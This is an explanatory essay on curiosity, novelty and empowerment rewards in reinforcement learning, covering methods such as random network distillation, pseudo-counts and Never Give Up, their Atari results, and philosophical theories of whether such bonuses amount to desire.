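# Curiosity, Novelty and Empowerment Rewards as Machine Counterparts of Intrinsic Appetites

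## How a learning agent comes to reward itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, which in most applications scores success at a task that somebody has set, such as winning points in a game. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built agents that compute part of their own reward, which they get by being surprised, reaching unfamiliar places or keeping control over what happens next. These rewards resemble what psychologists have long called intrinsic motivation in humans and animals, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Whether the term fits a machine depends partly on how the agent works and partly on what it means to want something.

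### Reward now and reward later

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and the agent learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward over time.

For example, an agent might start at the foot of a small T-shaped maze, one square below the junction. The left arm is a dead end, and the right arm leads through one more square to the exit. The agent receives a reward of 1 for stepping into the exit and 0 for every other move. Its observation is the square it stands on, its actions are steps into neighbouring squares, and its policy is a list of which step to take from each square.

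Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is the reward it can expect from now on, usually discounted so that later reward counts for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the agent takes the shortest route, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the junction 0.9 and the start 0.81. The junction never gives any reward itself, but it has a high value because it leads to the exit. Haas gives a similar example in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Although grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not rewarding in itself, it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be.

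Agents have to learn these values, and many do it by correcting each estimate towards the one that follows. Haas compares this to weather forecasting. Someone who on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives 60%, can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. In the maze, the first arrival at the exit raises the estimate for the square beside it. Later visits spread some of that value back to the junction, and then to the start. Until the agent finds a reward, though, every estimate stays at zero and there is no value to spread. This hardly matters in a maze this small, where an agent that is equally likely to take any open direction will reach the exit after 13 moves on average.

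### When the reward is too rare to find

The standard example of a task where it does matter is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player steers a character through 24 rooms full of traps. The first points come from a golden key in the first room. To reach it, the character has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. This takes about 70 single-action decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026).

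Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of getting through each of five stages. If, for example, random play got through each stage one time in ten, it would get through all five one time in 100,000. In the real game, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

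The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps to the reward. Salimans and Chen also study a toy task, a walk along a cliff on which one of two actions leads to the next square and the other leads over the edge and back to the start. With N squares, an agent needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> random steps before its first reward, or roughly a thousand for ten squares and a million for twenty. *Montezuma's Revenge* is much easier than the cliff walk, because many different sequences of moves reach the key. If only one sequence of 70 moves did, no computer would ever find it by chance. Even so, the game was too hard for DQN, a well-known agent that learns Atari games from the pixels on the screen and explores by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rates highest. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a score of 0 for DQN after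 200 million frames of training.

Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by using a recording of a person who had already done the exploring. Their agent began each game near the end of the recording. Once it had mastered that stretch, it began a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It never had far to search, so its learning time on a task like the cliff walk grew with the square of N instead of exponentially, and it scored 74,500 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

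### Adding a reward of the agent's own

An intrinsic reward is a way of managing without that person. The usual recipe is a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The extrinsic reward, $r_{\text{ext}}$, measures success at a task set from outside the agent. The intrinsic reward, $r_{\text{int}}$, comes from the agent's own predictions, memory or options, whatever the task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum as the main way of combining the two. The weight β sets how much they count relative to each other, and an intrinsic reward added in this way is called a bonus. The weight on either reward can be zero, so an agent can also learn from intrinsic reward alone.

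With the corridors of the T-maze stretched to a thousand squares each, the agent can be given a bonus of 0.1 for every square it enters for the first time. It then earns a reward from its first move, so it has something to learn from long before it finds the exit. Once it has entered every square, only the exit gives a reward.

The three most relevant families of intrinsic reward here are surprise, novelty and control rewards. An agent receives a surprise reward when its world model, which predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions, turns out to be wrong or to need revision. Novelty rewards are larger the less often the agent has visited a state or one like it. The agent receives a control reward for being where its actions make a large difference to what it will observe later. Empowerment is the best-known control reward.

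An intrinsic reward differs from an extrinsic one in what it depends on. A programmer writes or chooses both, and the learning algorithm uses only their sum, which doesn't show how much came from each. Aubret and colleagues treat an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment, unaffected by the agent's earlier experience there: reaching the exit earns 1 point on the first visit and on the thousandth. An intrinsic reward depends on a comparison between pieces of information, regardless of what they mean, so the same square can earn a reward today and none tomorrow because the agent's memory has changed. By this definition, hunger is extrinsic even though it arises inside the body, because it reaches the learning system as another incoming signal and its influence depends on what that signal stands for.

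Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that there is a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Location cannot separate them, because even when food or praise comes from outside, the signal that drives an animal's learning arises in its own nervous system. Barto proposes a continuum from rewards for behaviour that bears directly on survival and reproduction, like eating, towards rewards for play and exploration, which help an animal less directly and less certainly. Haas asks where an animal's rewards come from, since nobody assigns them, and quotes the conclusion that they "must be intrinsic". In that sense even the reward of eating is intrinsic, so the word has at least two meanings in this literature. In "intrinsic reward" it has the narrower one, which concerns how an agent computes a number. Natural selection shaped what dogs find rewarding,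 yet few people conclude that dogs do not really want food. Similarly, a programmer's choice of reward formula does not settle much about an agent's desires either way.

A measure of novelty can guide exploration without serving as a reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe training on extrinsic plus intrinsic reward as the dominant approach to exploration and offer an alternative. Their program runs many copies of a game, each acting at random. At intervals it selects the copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state, and restarts any copies that have died from that point. No policy is trained during the search. Afterwards they train one on the game's own points, using the routes the search found, and it averages 196,312 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They cite a published score of 8,152 for an agent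 that received the same novelty measure as a reward. The comparison is uneven because the search can return the game to any saved state, which the other agent could not do. Agents that learn from a single unbroken stream of play still struggle with the hardest Atari games, as Lintunen and Machado found with theirs. But when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure from their search, exploration failed. The measure was therefore guiding the search without rewarding any agent, which shows that a novelty signal can be useful even when nothing desires novelty.

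### Measuring information with a coin

Many intrinsic rewards rest on two quantities from information theory, and a coin is enough to explain both. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly to expect an outcome, so each side of a fair coin has a probability of 0.5. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is before the toss, or equivalently how much information it takes, on average, to settle it:

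$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since guessing heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a given set of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely.

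Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first minus whatever uncertainty remains once the second is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin after it lands and announces the result. If the friend is always right, the announcement carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend ignores the coin and guesses, it carries none. If the friend is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the announcement carries about 0.53 bits.

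The same calculation measures control when an action replaces the coin and a later observation replaces the announcement. An agent that picks with equal probability between two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green, has 1 bit of influence over the light. If the wires are cut, it has none, even if the light keeps flickering. Empowerment builds on this idea. The flickering light also shows why entropy alone is a poor guide to what is worth exploring, because a source can be highly unpredictable and still offer nothing to learn.

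### Appetites, ends and means

Ordinary talk about wanting already distinguishes appetites, intrinsic desires and instrumental desires. An appetite is a recurring motivation, such as hunger, that rises with need and subsides when satisfied. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the welfare of one's children and the success of a favourite team as plausible objects of intrinsic desire. It adds that a single desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The wish to grind coffee beans, by contrast, is normally only instrumental, and it disappears if the person is given a full cup of coffee.

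Behaviour alone may not reveal whether motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues borrow an example from psychology in which two pupils do their mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. An observer who watched them for an evening might see no difference, but if the school abolished grades, the pupil working for the grade would probably stop.

Appetites and intrinsic desires overlap. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is a "pure underived desire to eat", although its function in the body is to keep energy in balance. A hungry person can want lunch without having any view about energy balance. A fan's wish for the team to win is also intrinsic, but it does not build up and subside as hunger does. Curiosity is arguably both an appetite and an intrinsic desire. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, argues that it is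 an intrinsic desire for knowledge, and also describes it as a kind of appetite for surprise. Part of the evidence is that rats deprived of food for 24 hours and then returned to a cage with fresh bedding explore the bedding before they touch the food in front of them, which would be strange if exploring were only a way of finding food.

Reward can be loosely compared to intrinsic desire, and value to instrumental desire. People form an instrumental desire when they see that one thing would make another thing they already want more likely. Similarly, value spreads back from the exit of the maze to the junction. On this comparison, an agent that earns reward only at the exit explores, if at all, as a means of getting there. If it also earns a bonus for reaching new squares, exploring is rewarded in itself.

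It is unclear whether rewarding an agent for surprise, novelty or control makes it want them. The bonus is a number that changes the agent's policy during training, and this could produce quite different agents. One might represent unfamiliar squares as places to get to and plan routes to them. Another might have learned some habits of turning left and right that happened to collect the bonus in its training mazes. The designer's purpose doesn't settle which kind of agent results, since designers mostly add a bonus because they want a higher score in the game. Philosophers also disagree about whether a desire is fundamentally a disposition to act, a disposition to feel pleasure or a driver of learning, and the same agent could have desires on one of these accounts but not on another.

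## Rewards for surprise and novelty, and how they are computed

To reward itself for surprise, an agent needs predictions that can turn out wrong. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described an agent with a controller that picks the actions and a separate neural network, the world model, that makes the predictions. (A neural network is a program with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts gradually until the outputs are close to the right answers.) Earlier agents gathered experience for the world model by makeshift methods such as acting at random. Schmidhuber used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train the controller to bring about situations where it had come to expect the world model to improve. In a test environment with some randomness, this could work better than the older methods.

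Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) used a simpler reward, the size of the error in the world model's prediction of each new observation. This error both trains the world model and rewards the controller, so the controller learns to steer towards whatever the world model predicts badly. The world model then usually improves there, the reward shrinks, and the controller moves on. In large neural networks, improvement is much harder to measure than error, and many later curiosity rewards also use prediction error.

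There are two common ways to measure the error. If the world model gives probabilities, the reward can be the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In bits, an outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, one with a probability of one in a hundred has about 6.6, and a certain outcome has 0. If the world model gives a single guess, the reward is usually the squared distance between the guess and the outcome. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this as surprisal too, assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on the guess.

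### Predicting features instead of pixels

For an agent that sees through a camera or a game screen, the obvious thing to predict is the next image, pixel by pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why this fails with the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No world model can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent with a reward for pixel error could go on watching the tree indefinitely, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. Their curiosity module predicts a short description of the image instead, and works out what belongs in the description as the agent plays:

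1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current image, $s_t$, into 288 numbers called features, $\phi(s_t)$. It does the same with the next image, $s_{t+1}$.
2. An inverse model receives both sets of features and guesses which action the agent took in between. Its mistakes train the inverse model and the encoder.
3. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.
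4. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

When the agent turns left, the whole view slides to the right. The features have to preserve this slide because it shows which action the agent took. The leaves carry no information about the action, so training does not push the encoder to record them, and they should not affect the reward.

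Burda and colleagues note that features learned from actions may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover anything that can affect the agent, including things outside its control, such as a car driven by someone else. But a car across the street may reveal as little about the agent's own last action as the leaves do, so the features may omit it.

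Guessing the action also prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features, since the action cannot be inferred from identical features. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could learn such features, and the forward model would then never be wrong. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses an inverse model to prevent this while training a complete world model. In the 2017 module, the encoder is used only to compute the reward, and the policy has its own encoder.

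Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 point for finding a vest. When the shortest route took 270 steps, an agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest, while the curious agent, which predicted learned features, found it every time. A version that predicted pixels also found it every time, but it did much worse when the researchers covered 40% of the image with flickering white noise, while the agent with learned features still succeeded. At 350 steps, only the agent with learned features found the vest, in two of its three runs. An agent given random numbers as a bonus never reached it, so it is unlikely that just any extra reward would have worked.

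### Playing games on curiosity alone

In those runs the agent was also rewarded for finding a vest. Burda and colleagues removed extrinsic reward, along with the signal that a game has ended, and trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. They recorded game scores only to track the agents' progress.

With features learned by guessing actions, the curious agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Pathak and colleagues' agent, driven by curiosity alone, covered just over 30% of the first level and stopped near a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. With far more training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, Burda and colleagues' agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game *Pong*, neither side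 had any reason to win, and the rallies grew longer until they broke the program that runs the game.

Curiosity rewards and game scores often rise together in these games, and Burda and colleagues suspect that this is because of how the games are designed. Designers who want to keep people playing make each success lead to new scenes. In *Breakout*, every brick the ball knocks out earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks to predict. But in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent can do worse than random play. High scores from curiosity alone therefore depend partly on how people design games, and the result might be different in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting.

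The study also compared ways of describing the screen. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, but random features, which come from passing each image through a neural network with random, untrained weights, worked surprisingly well. An agent that predicted these features outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games, almost as many as with learned features. Learned features seemed to have an advantage in unfamiliar surroundings. After training on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, they helped the agent on a later level with a different colour scheme, whereas random features did not.

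### Imitating a random network

A random network can also provide the prediction task itself. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The imitator network learns to produce the same numbers from the same screens. The bonus for reaching a screen is the squared distance between the two outputs.

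This works because a neural network is usually more accurate on inputs like those it has trained on, so the imitator's output is closer to the target's on familiar screens than on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, training the imitator mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In principle, the imitator could become a perfect copy of the target and stop signalling novelty, but ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

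In random network distillation, the bonus is the imitator's error in predicting the target's output for the screen the agent has already reached. The imitator receives only that screen, without an action, and does not predict what happens next. Because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, chance events in the game cannot make the right answer unpredictable, as they can when an agent predicts the next screen. Random network distillation is therefore a novelty reward, as the term is used here.

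In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. When Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the method and made the network predict the features of the next screen from the current one and the action, the average fell to 400. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated an action at random and the network could not predict which room would come next.

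Even without points to aim for, agents with the random-network bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. But they rarely saved the keys they needed to finish it. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish, the agent must reach the last two doors with two keys left, so it has to walk past doors it could open for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch a particular object, but not plans that span a whole level.

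*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, to make the bonus more consistent.

### Counting visits

The most direct measure of novelty is a count. If an agent has been in a state $n$ times, a common bonus is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With β set to 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which is why a poll needs four times as many respondents to halve its margin of error. The bonus thus reflects how uncertain the agent should still be about what a state leads to. In small environments, a bonus of this form comes with a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

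Counting visits works in a maze with numbered squares, but it fails in a video game, where moving an object by one pixel makes a new screen, so nearly every screen would have a count of zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by estimating counts from a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. The model can give a sensible probability to a new screen that resembles earlier ones.

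Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a screen just before training on it, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same screen just after. If the model were simply keeping a tally, ρ would be the screen's count divided by the total, and the new observation would add one to both. Bellemare and colleagues require the pseudo-count, $\hat{N}$, and a pseudo-total, $\hat{n}$, to behave in the same way:

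$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model does keep a tally, and a state has come up 3 times in 10, so ρ is 3/10. One more sighting makes it 4 in 11, so ρ′ is 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11, or 21/110, and the denominator is 4/11 − 3/10, or 7/110. Dividing gives 3, the true count.

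The formula is useful when there is no actual count to rely on. Suppose a screen has never appeared before but looks like many others, and the model raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03 after seeing it. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, so the agent treats the screen as if it had seen it about twice. A smaller rise would mean a higher pseudo-count, because one more example changes the model's estimate little when it has already been trained on many similar screens.

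Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero the first time the chicken reached the far side, and it then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It stayed at a fraction of the true count, but a bonus mainly needs to rank states correctly. They also proved that, for a certain class of models, the information gained from an observation is at most one divided by the pseudo-count, which connects counting to the older idea of rewarding an agent for what it learns.

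In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent learned to pass through 15 rooms, and its best run scored 6,600 points. The density model was crude, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced it with a neural network to test how much a better model of the images improves exploration.

### Novelty within a single game

Bonuses that depend on an agent's whole history fade as the environment becomes familiar. The agent may then get little reward for going down a well-known corridor, even when it is the only way to rooms the agent has never entered. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a second kind of novelty that resets with each game, or episode.

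Their agent begins every episode with an empty memory. At each step it describes the screen with features learned by predicting its own actions, as in Pathak and colleagues' module, and compares them with the most similar entries in the memory. The similarities add up to an approximate count of visits in this episode, and the episodic reward is one divided by the square root of that count. The agent then stores the new features. A random-network bonus multiplies the episodic reward by a factor between 1 and 5, so places new to the agent over its whole life give a larger reward. Once everything is familiar, the factor settles at 1, but the episodic reward returns with each new episode.

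The choice of features affects how well the agent explores. One experiment used a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same picture twice. An agent with only the random-network bonus did not explore the maze, because it could collect novelty rewards from the changing colours by stepping back and forth between two squares. An agent with features tied to its own actions searched each branch to the end before turning back.

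A permanent bonus creates its own problem because the agent never stops pursuing it. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, and reports scores from the policy whose weight is zero. In *Pong*, a version with a single policy and a permanent bonus lost by an average of 9.4 points, while the full agent won by an average of 19.6 out of a possible 21.

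The two kinds of novelty helped in different games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, removing lifelong novelty from the single-policy version cut its average score from 8,700 to 3,000. In *Pitfall!*, a jungle game where agents without human help had never scored above zero, removing it raised the average from 9,400 to 15,200, although scores varied widely between runs. The researchers suggest that many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so new ones barely register as novel, while the on-screen clock creates meaningless novelty.

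*Agent57* refines the same agent. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) found that it was hard to estimate both kinds of reward with one network, and they illustrate the conflict with a coin in an empty room. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. A policy that plays for points walks straight to the coin, while a policy with a large novelty bonus avoids it and visits every other square. Agent57 therefore estimates the value of points and the value of novelty in separate networks. For each episode, a selector also picks a policy based on which ones have recently scored the most points, so the weight given to novelty depends on the game score.

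Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Never Give Up had beaten it on 51, and an agent with a similar selector but no novelty reward beat it on 54. Most Atari games evidently do not need a curiosity bonus, and the case for using one depends on a few games in which points are very rare.

### Scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* over time

| Year | Agent | Use of surprise or novelty | Score |
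|---|---|---|---|
| | Average human player | | 4,753 |
| 2016 | Bellemare and colleagues | Pseudo-count bonus | 3,700 |
| 2018 | Burda and colleagues | None | 2,497 |
| 2018 | Same | Error in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| 2018 | Same | Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| 2018 | Same, with more copies of the game | Random network distillation | 10,070 |
| 2018 | Salimans and Chen | None; learns from a recording of a person | 74,500 |
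| 2020 | Never Give Up | Episodic and lifelong novelty | 10,400 |
| 2026 | Mhammedi and Cohan | Novelty guides a search, with no bonus | 196,312 |

Differences between rows do not always come from the reward, because most of Burda and colleagues' agents trained on about 2 billion frames of play and Never Give Up trained on 35 billion. The fairest comparisons change little besides the reward. The agent on which Never Give Up is based averaged 2,300 in this game without a bonus and 10,400 with random network distillation alone. Never Give Up's episodic memory therefore added nothing to the average here, though it was decisive in *Pitfall!*.

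Later agents have overtaken these in speed and in score. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on its last game. MEME, an agent reported in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), averaged 83,683 points in *Alien* after 1 billion frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57. Agent57 was well ahead after 90 billion frames, however. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the two highest scores belong to Salimans and Chen and to Mhammedi and Cohan, whose methods can start from saved points in the game.

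### Error, unfamiliarity and rarity

Prediction error, an imitator's error and a visit count often rise and fall together, since a place the agent has seldom visited tends to look unfamiliar and be hard to predict. But one can stay high while the others fall almost to zero. Suppose a button in a maze tosses a fair coin and shows a picture of heads or tails on a screen. After 10,000 presses, a world model still cannot predict the result better than chance, so every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. The imitator's error is close to zero because both pictures are familiar by then. The agent has seen each picture about 5,000 times, so with β set to 1 the count bonus has dropped to 0.014.

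If we replace the coin with a lever that always opens the same door, and the world model gets this right after a single pull, prediction error gives no reward from then on. The count bonus is still 0.5 on the fourth pull and 0.1 on the hundredth, even though the agent has nothing left to find out. A count needs no world model, and Bellemare and colleagues' density model ignores the order in which screens appear. So an agent could have an excellent record of which screens are rare without being able to predict what any action will do.

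Rarity also depends on what counts as the same state. If the agent enters a new corridor that looks exactly like 99 others, a count kept by location gives the full first-visit bonus, while the imitator and a pseudo-count based on images give almost none.

None of these quantities directly measures learning. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish surprisal from learning progress, which is how much better the world model predicts an observation after learning from it. By that standard, the thousandth coin toss and the second pull of the lever are both worth nothing. If rewards like these did give an agent desires, the formula would affect what it wanted. A prediction-error reward would draw it to situations where its world model fails, random network distillation to unfamiliar sights, and a count-based reward to places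 it has rarely visited. Showing that any of these amounts to wanting to know something would take a further argument.

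## Whether a reward bonus gives an agent a desire

One theory of desire makes it fairly easy for a machine to want something. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). For an agent with a bonus, it supports a short argument:

1. To desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, in a way that drives reward learning.
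2. An agent with a bonus for surprise, novelty or control represents surprise, novelty or control in that way.
3. The agent therefore desires surprise, novelty or control for its own sake.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but both are open to doubt. Schroeder's view of desire is a minority view, and whether an agent represents its bonus depends on how its designers built it.

### Desire as part of reward learning

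Someone who wants tea will usually go and make some, find the thought of it pleasant and keep returning to that thought. Schroeder looked for the common cause of these in the brain and settled on the reward system, which releases dopamine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder takes the output of this system to be an unconscious kind of learning and identifies desires with the mechanism behind it. On this view, acting and feeling pleasure are effects of desire rather than desire itself. Haas quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's comparison with H2O, "the unfamiliar essence of water", which people drank long before anyone knew what it was made of.

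The argument also has to connect two meanings of "reward", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* points out. In learning theory, a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In ordinary speech, it is something a person wanted and got. If the two are the same, a theory of how rewards drive learning is also a theory of wanting. A sceptic about machines can object here, because programmers can call any number a reward, whether or not anything wants it.

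*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a reward system that compares the reward it is receiving with the reward it expected at that moment, and uses the difference as a learning signal. In the maze, the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for each new square, and we can ignore future rewards here. The first bonus is unexpected, so the signal is +0.1 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Once the agent expects the bonus, the signal is zero if it gets the bonus and −0.1 if it lands on an old square instead.

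The learning signal is separate from any prediction-error reward. An agent that expects a large prediction-error reward and gets exactly that has a learning signal of zero.

Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, a beginning dancer who takes a backward step in sync with a more experienced partner. The partner smiles, Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal, and Juan becomes more likely to take that step again. On their theory, Juan wants the smile, or more likely the approval behind it. He has this desire even while asleep, so it is a lasting arrangement of his reward system rather than the momentary signal. Under that arrangement, representing the partner's approval would help to produce such a signal.

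The theory doesn't require a body or feelings. Tan (2019) concludes in an undergraduate thesis, *Can Machines Have Desires?*, that it allows some reinforcement learning programs to have desires, provided that they can represent what they desire. Tan's main case is the actor-critic agent, in which an actor picks the actions and a critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this permissiveness as a problem, because under the theory a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds or having any urge to do something about the weather.

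Schroeder can answer that the true nature of a thing often sounds odd at first. But the comparison with water raises a problem for attributing desires to machines. If desire is whatever the dopamine system does in mammals, a program that follows the same formula might be like a clear liquid with a different chemical composition, which would not be water. The argument about curious agents works only if the essence of desire is the calculation rather than the tissue. Pober allows for this by defining the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and what it computes in between, and treating the dopamine circuit as the form it takes in mammals.

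Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with what the reward system treats as a reward on receipt, while Pober identifies it with what the system predicts will be rewarding. Pober gives the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting the host, and loves them. If desire depended on reward at receipt, Marge would seem to have wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's account, the relevant part of a curious agent is its forecast of the bonus rather than the bonus itself. Agent57's separate estimate of the value of novelty is a forecast of this kind.

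On Haas's account, desiring something means attributing reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. This includes instrumental desires, which Arpaly and Schroeder's theory leaves out, so an agent with a bonus for new squares could desire both the unvisited squares and the familiar junction that leads to them. Haas adds that philosophers might eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with reward and expected value. That would leave little to argue about in the case of a curious agent, because an engineer can print out both quantities.

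### What rival theories imply about a curious agent

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A trained curious agent easily meets this standard, but the standard is too weak, because people who stutter are disposed to stutter and do not want to. A better version requires a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring the thing about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet wants a mango if she is ready to go to the fridge, go to the store or ask a friend, depending on what she thinks will work.

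On this version, whether a reward bonus gives an agent a desire depends on the agent. In Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, the forward model's predictions are the closest thing the agent has to beliefs about its actions. But the module uses them only to calculate the bonus, and the policy selects actions without using them. Surprise has therefore shaped the agent's habits, but predictions of surprise play no part in its choice of actions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a looser definition, on which desires are representations of a target state or rankings of several such states, and finds good reason to attribute them to many AI systems. An agent that ranks unexplored squares above explored ones would presumably have a desire under this definition.

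Philosophers who reject action-based theories of desire often cite Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so he does not seem to want the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder, who defend a reward theory of desire, can agree, because a bare disposition to act is not a reward. Pober mentions a harder case, a modified Radioman whose reward system also produces the right signal when he turns on a radio. An agent with a novelty bonus is similar, because someone attached a reward to one kind of event and the agent may have no other concerns that would make sense of pursuing it. If the modified Radioman does not want the radios on, the reward theory is too broad, and the agent's bonus is not enough for a desire either. But he is a less clear case than the original Radioman, because he would learn new ways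 of getting to radios, which looks more like wanting.

Pleasure-based theories instead hold that to want something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming true and dislike its seeming false. Galen Strawson, who defends such a theory, holds that desire requires consciousness. If he is right, a reward bonus alone would not give an agent desires. Carolyn Morillo identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine in the reward system, which brings pleasure-based theories closer to Schroeder's. But rats that have lost their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes, which suggests that the system is at most one cause of pleasure. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that some pleasure is unconscious, such as the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat.

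Other philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Schroeder's view that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied, and suggest that software agents could experience pleasure if they represented such increases. But on this view an agent needs desires before it can have pleasure, so the view could not be used to show that a curious agent has its first desire.

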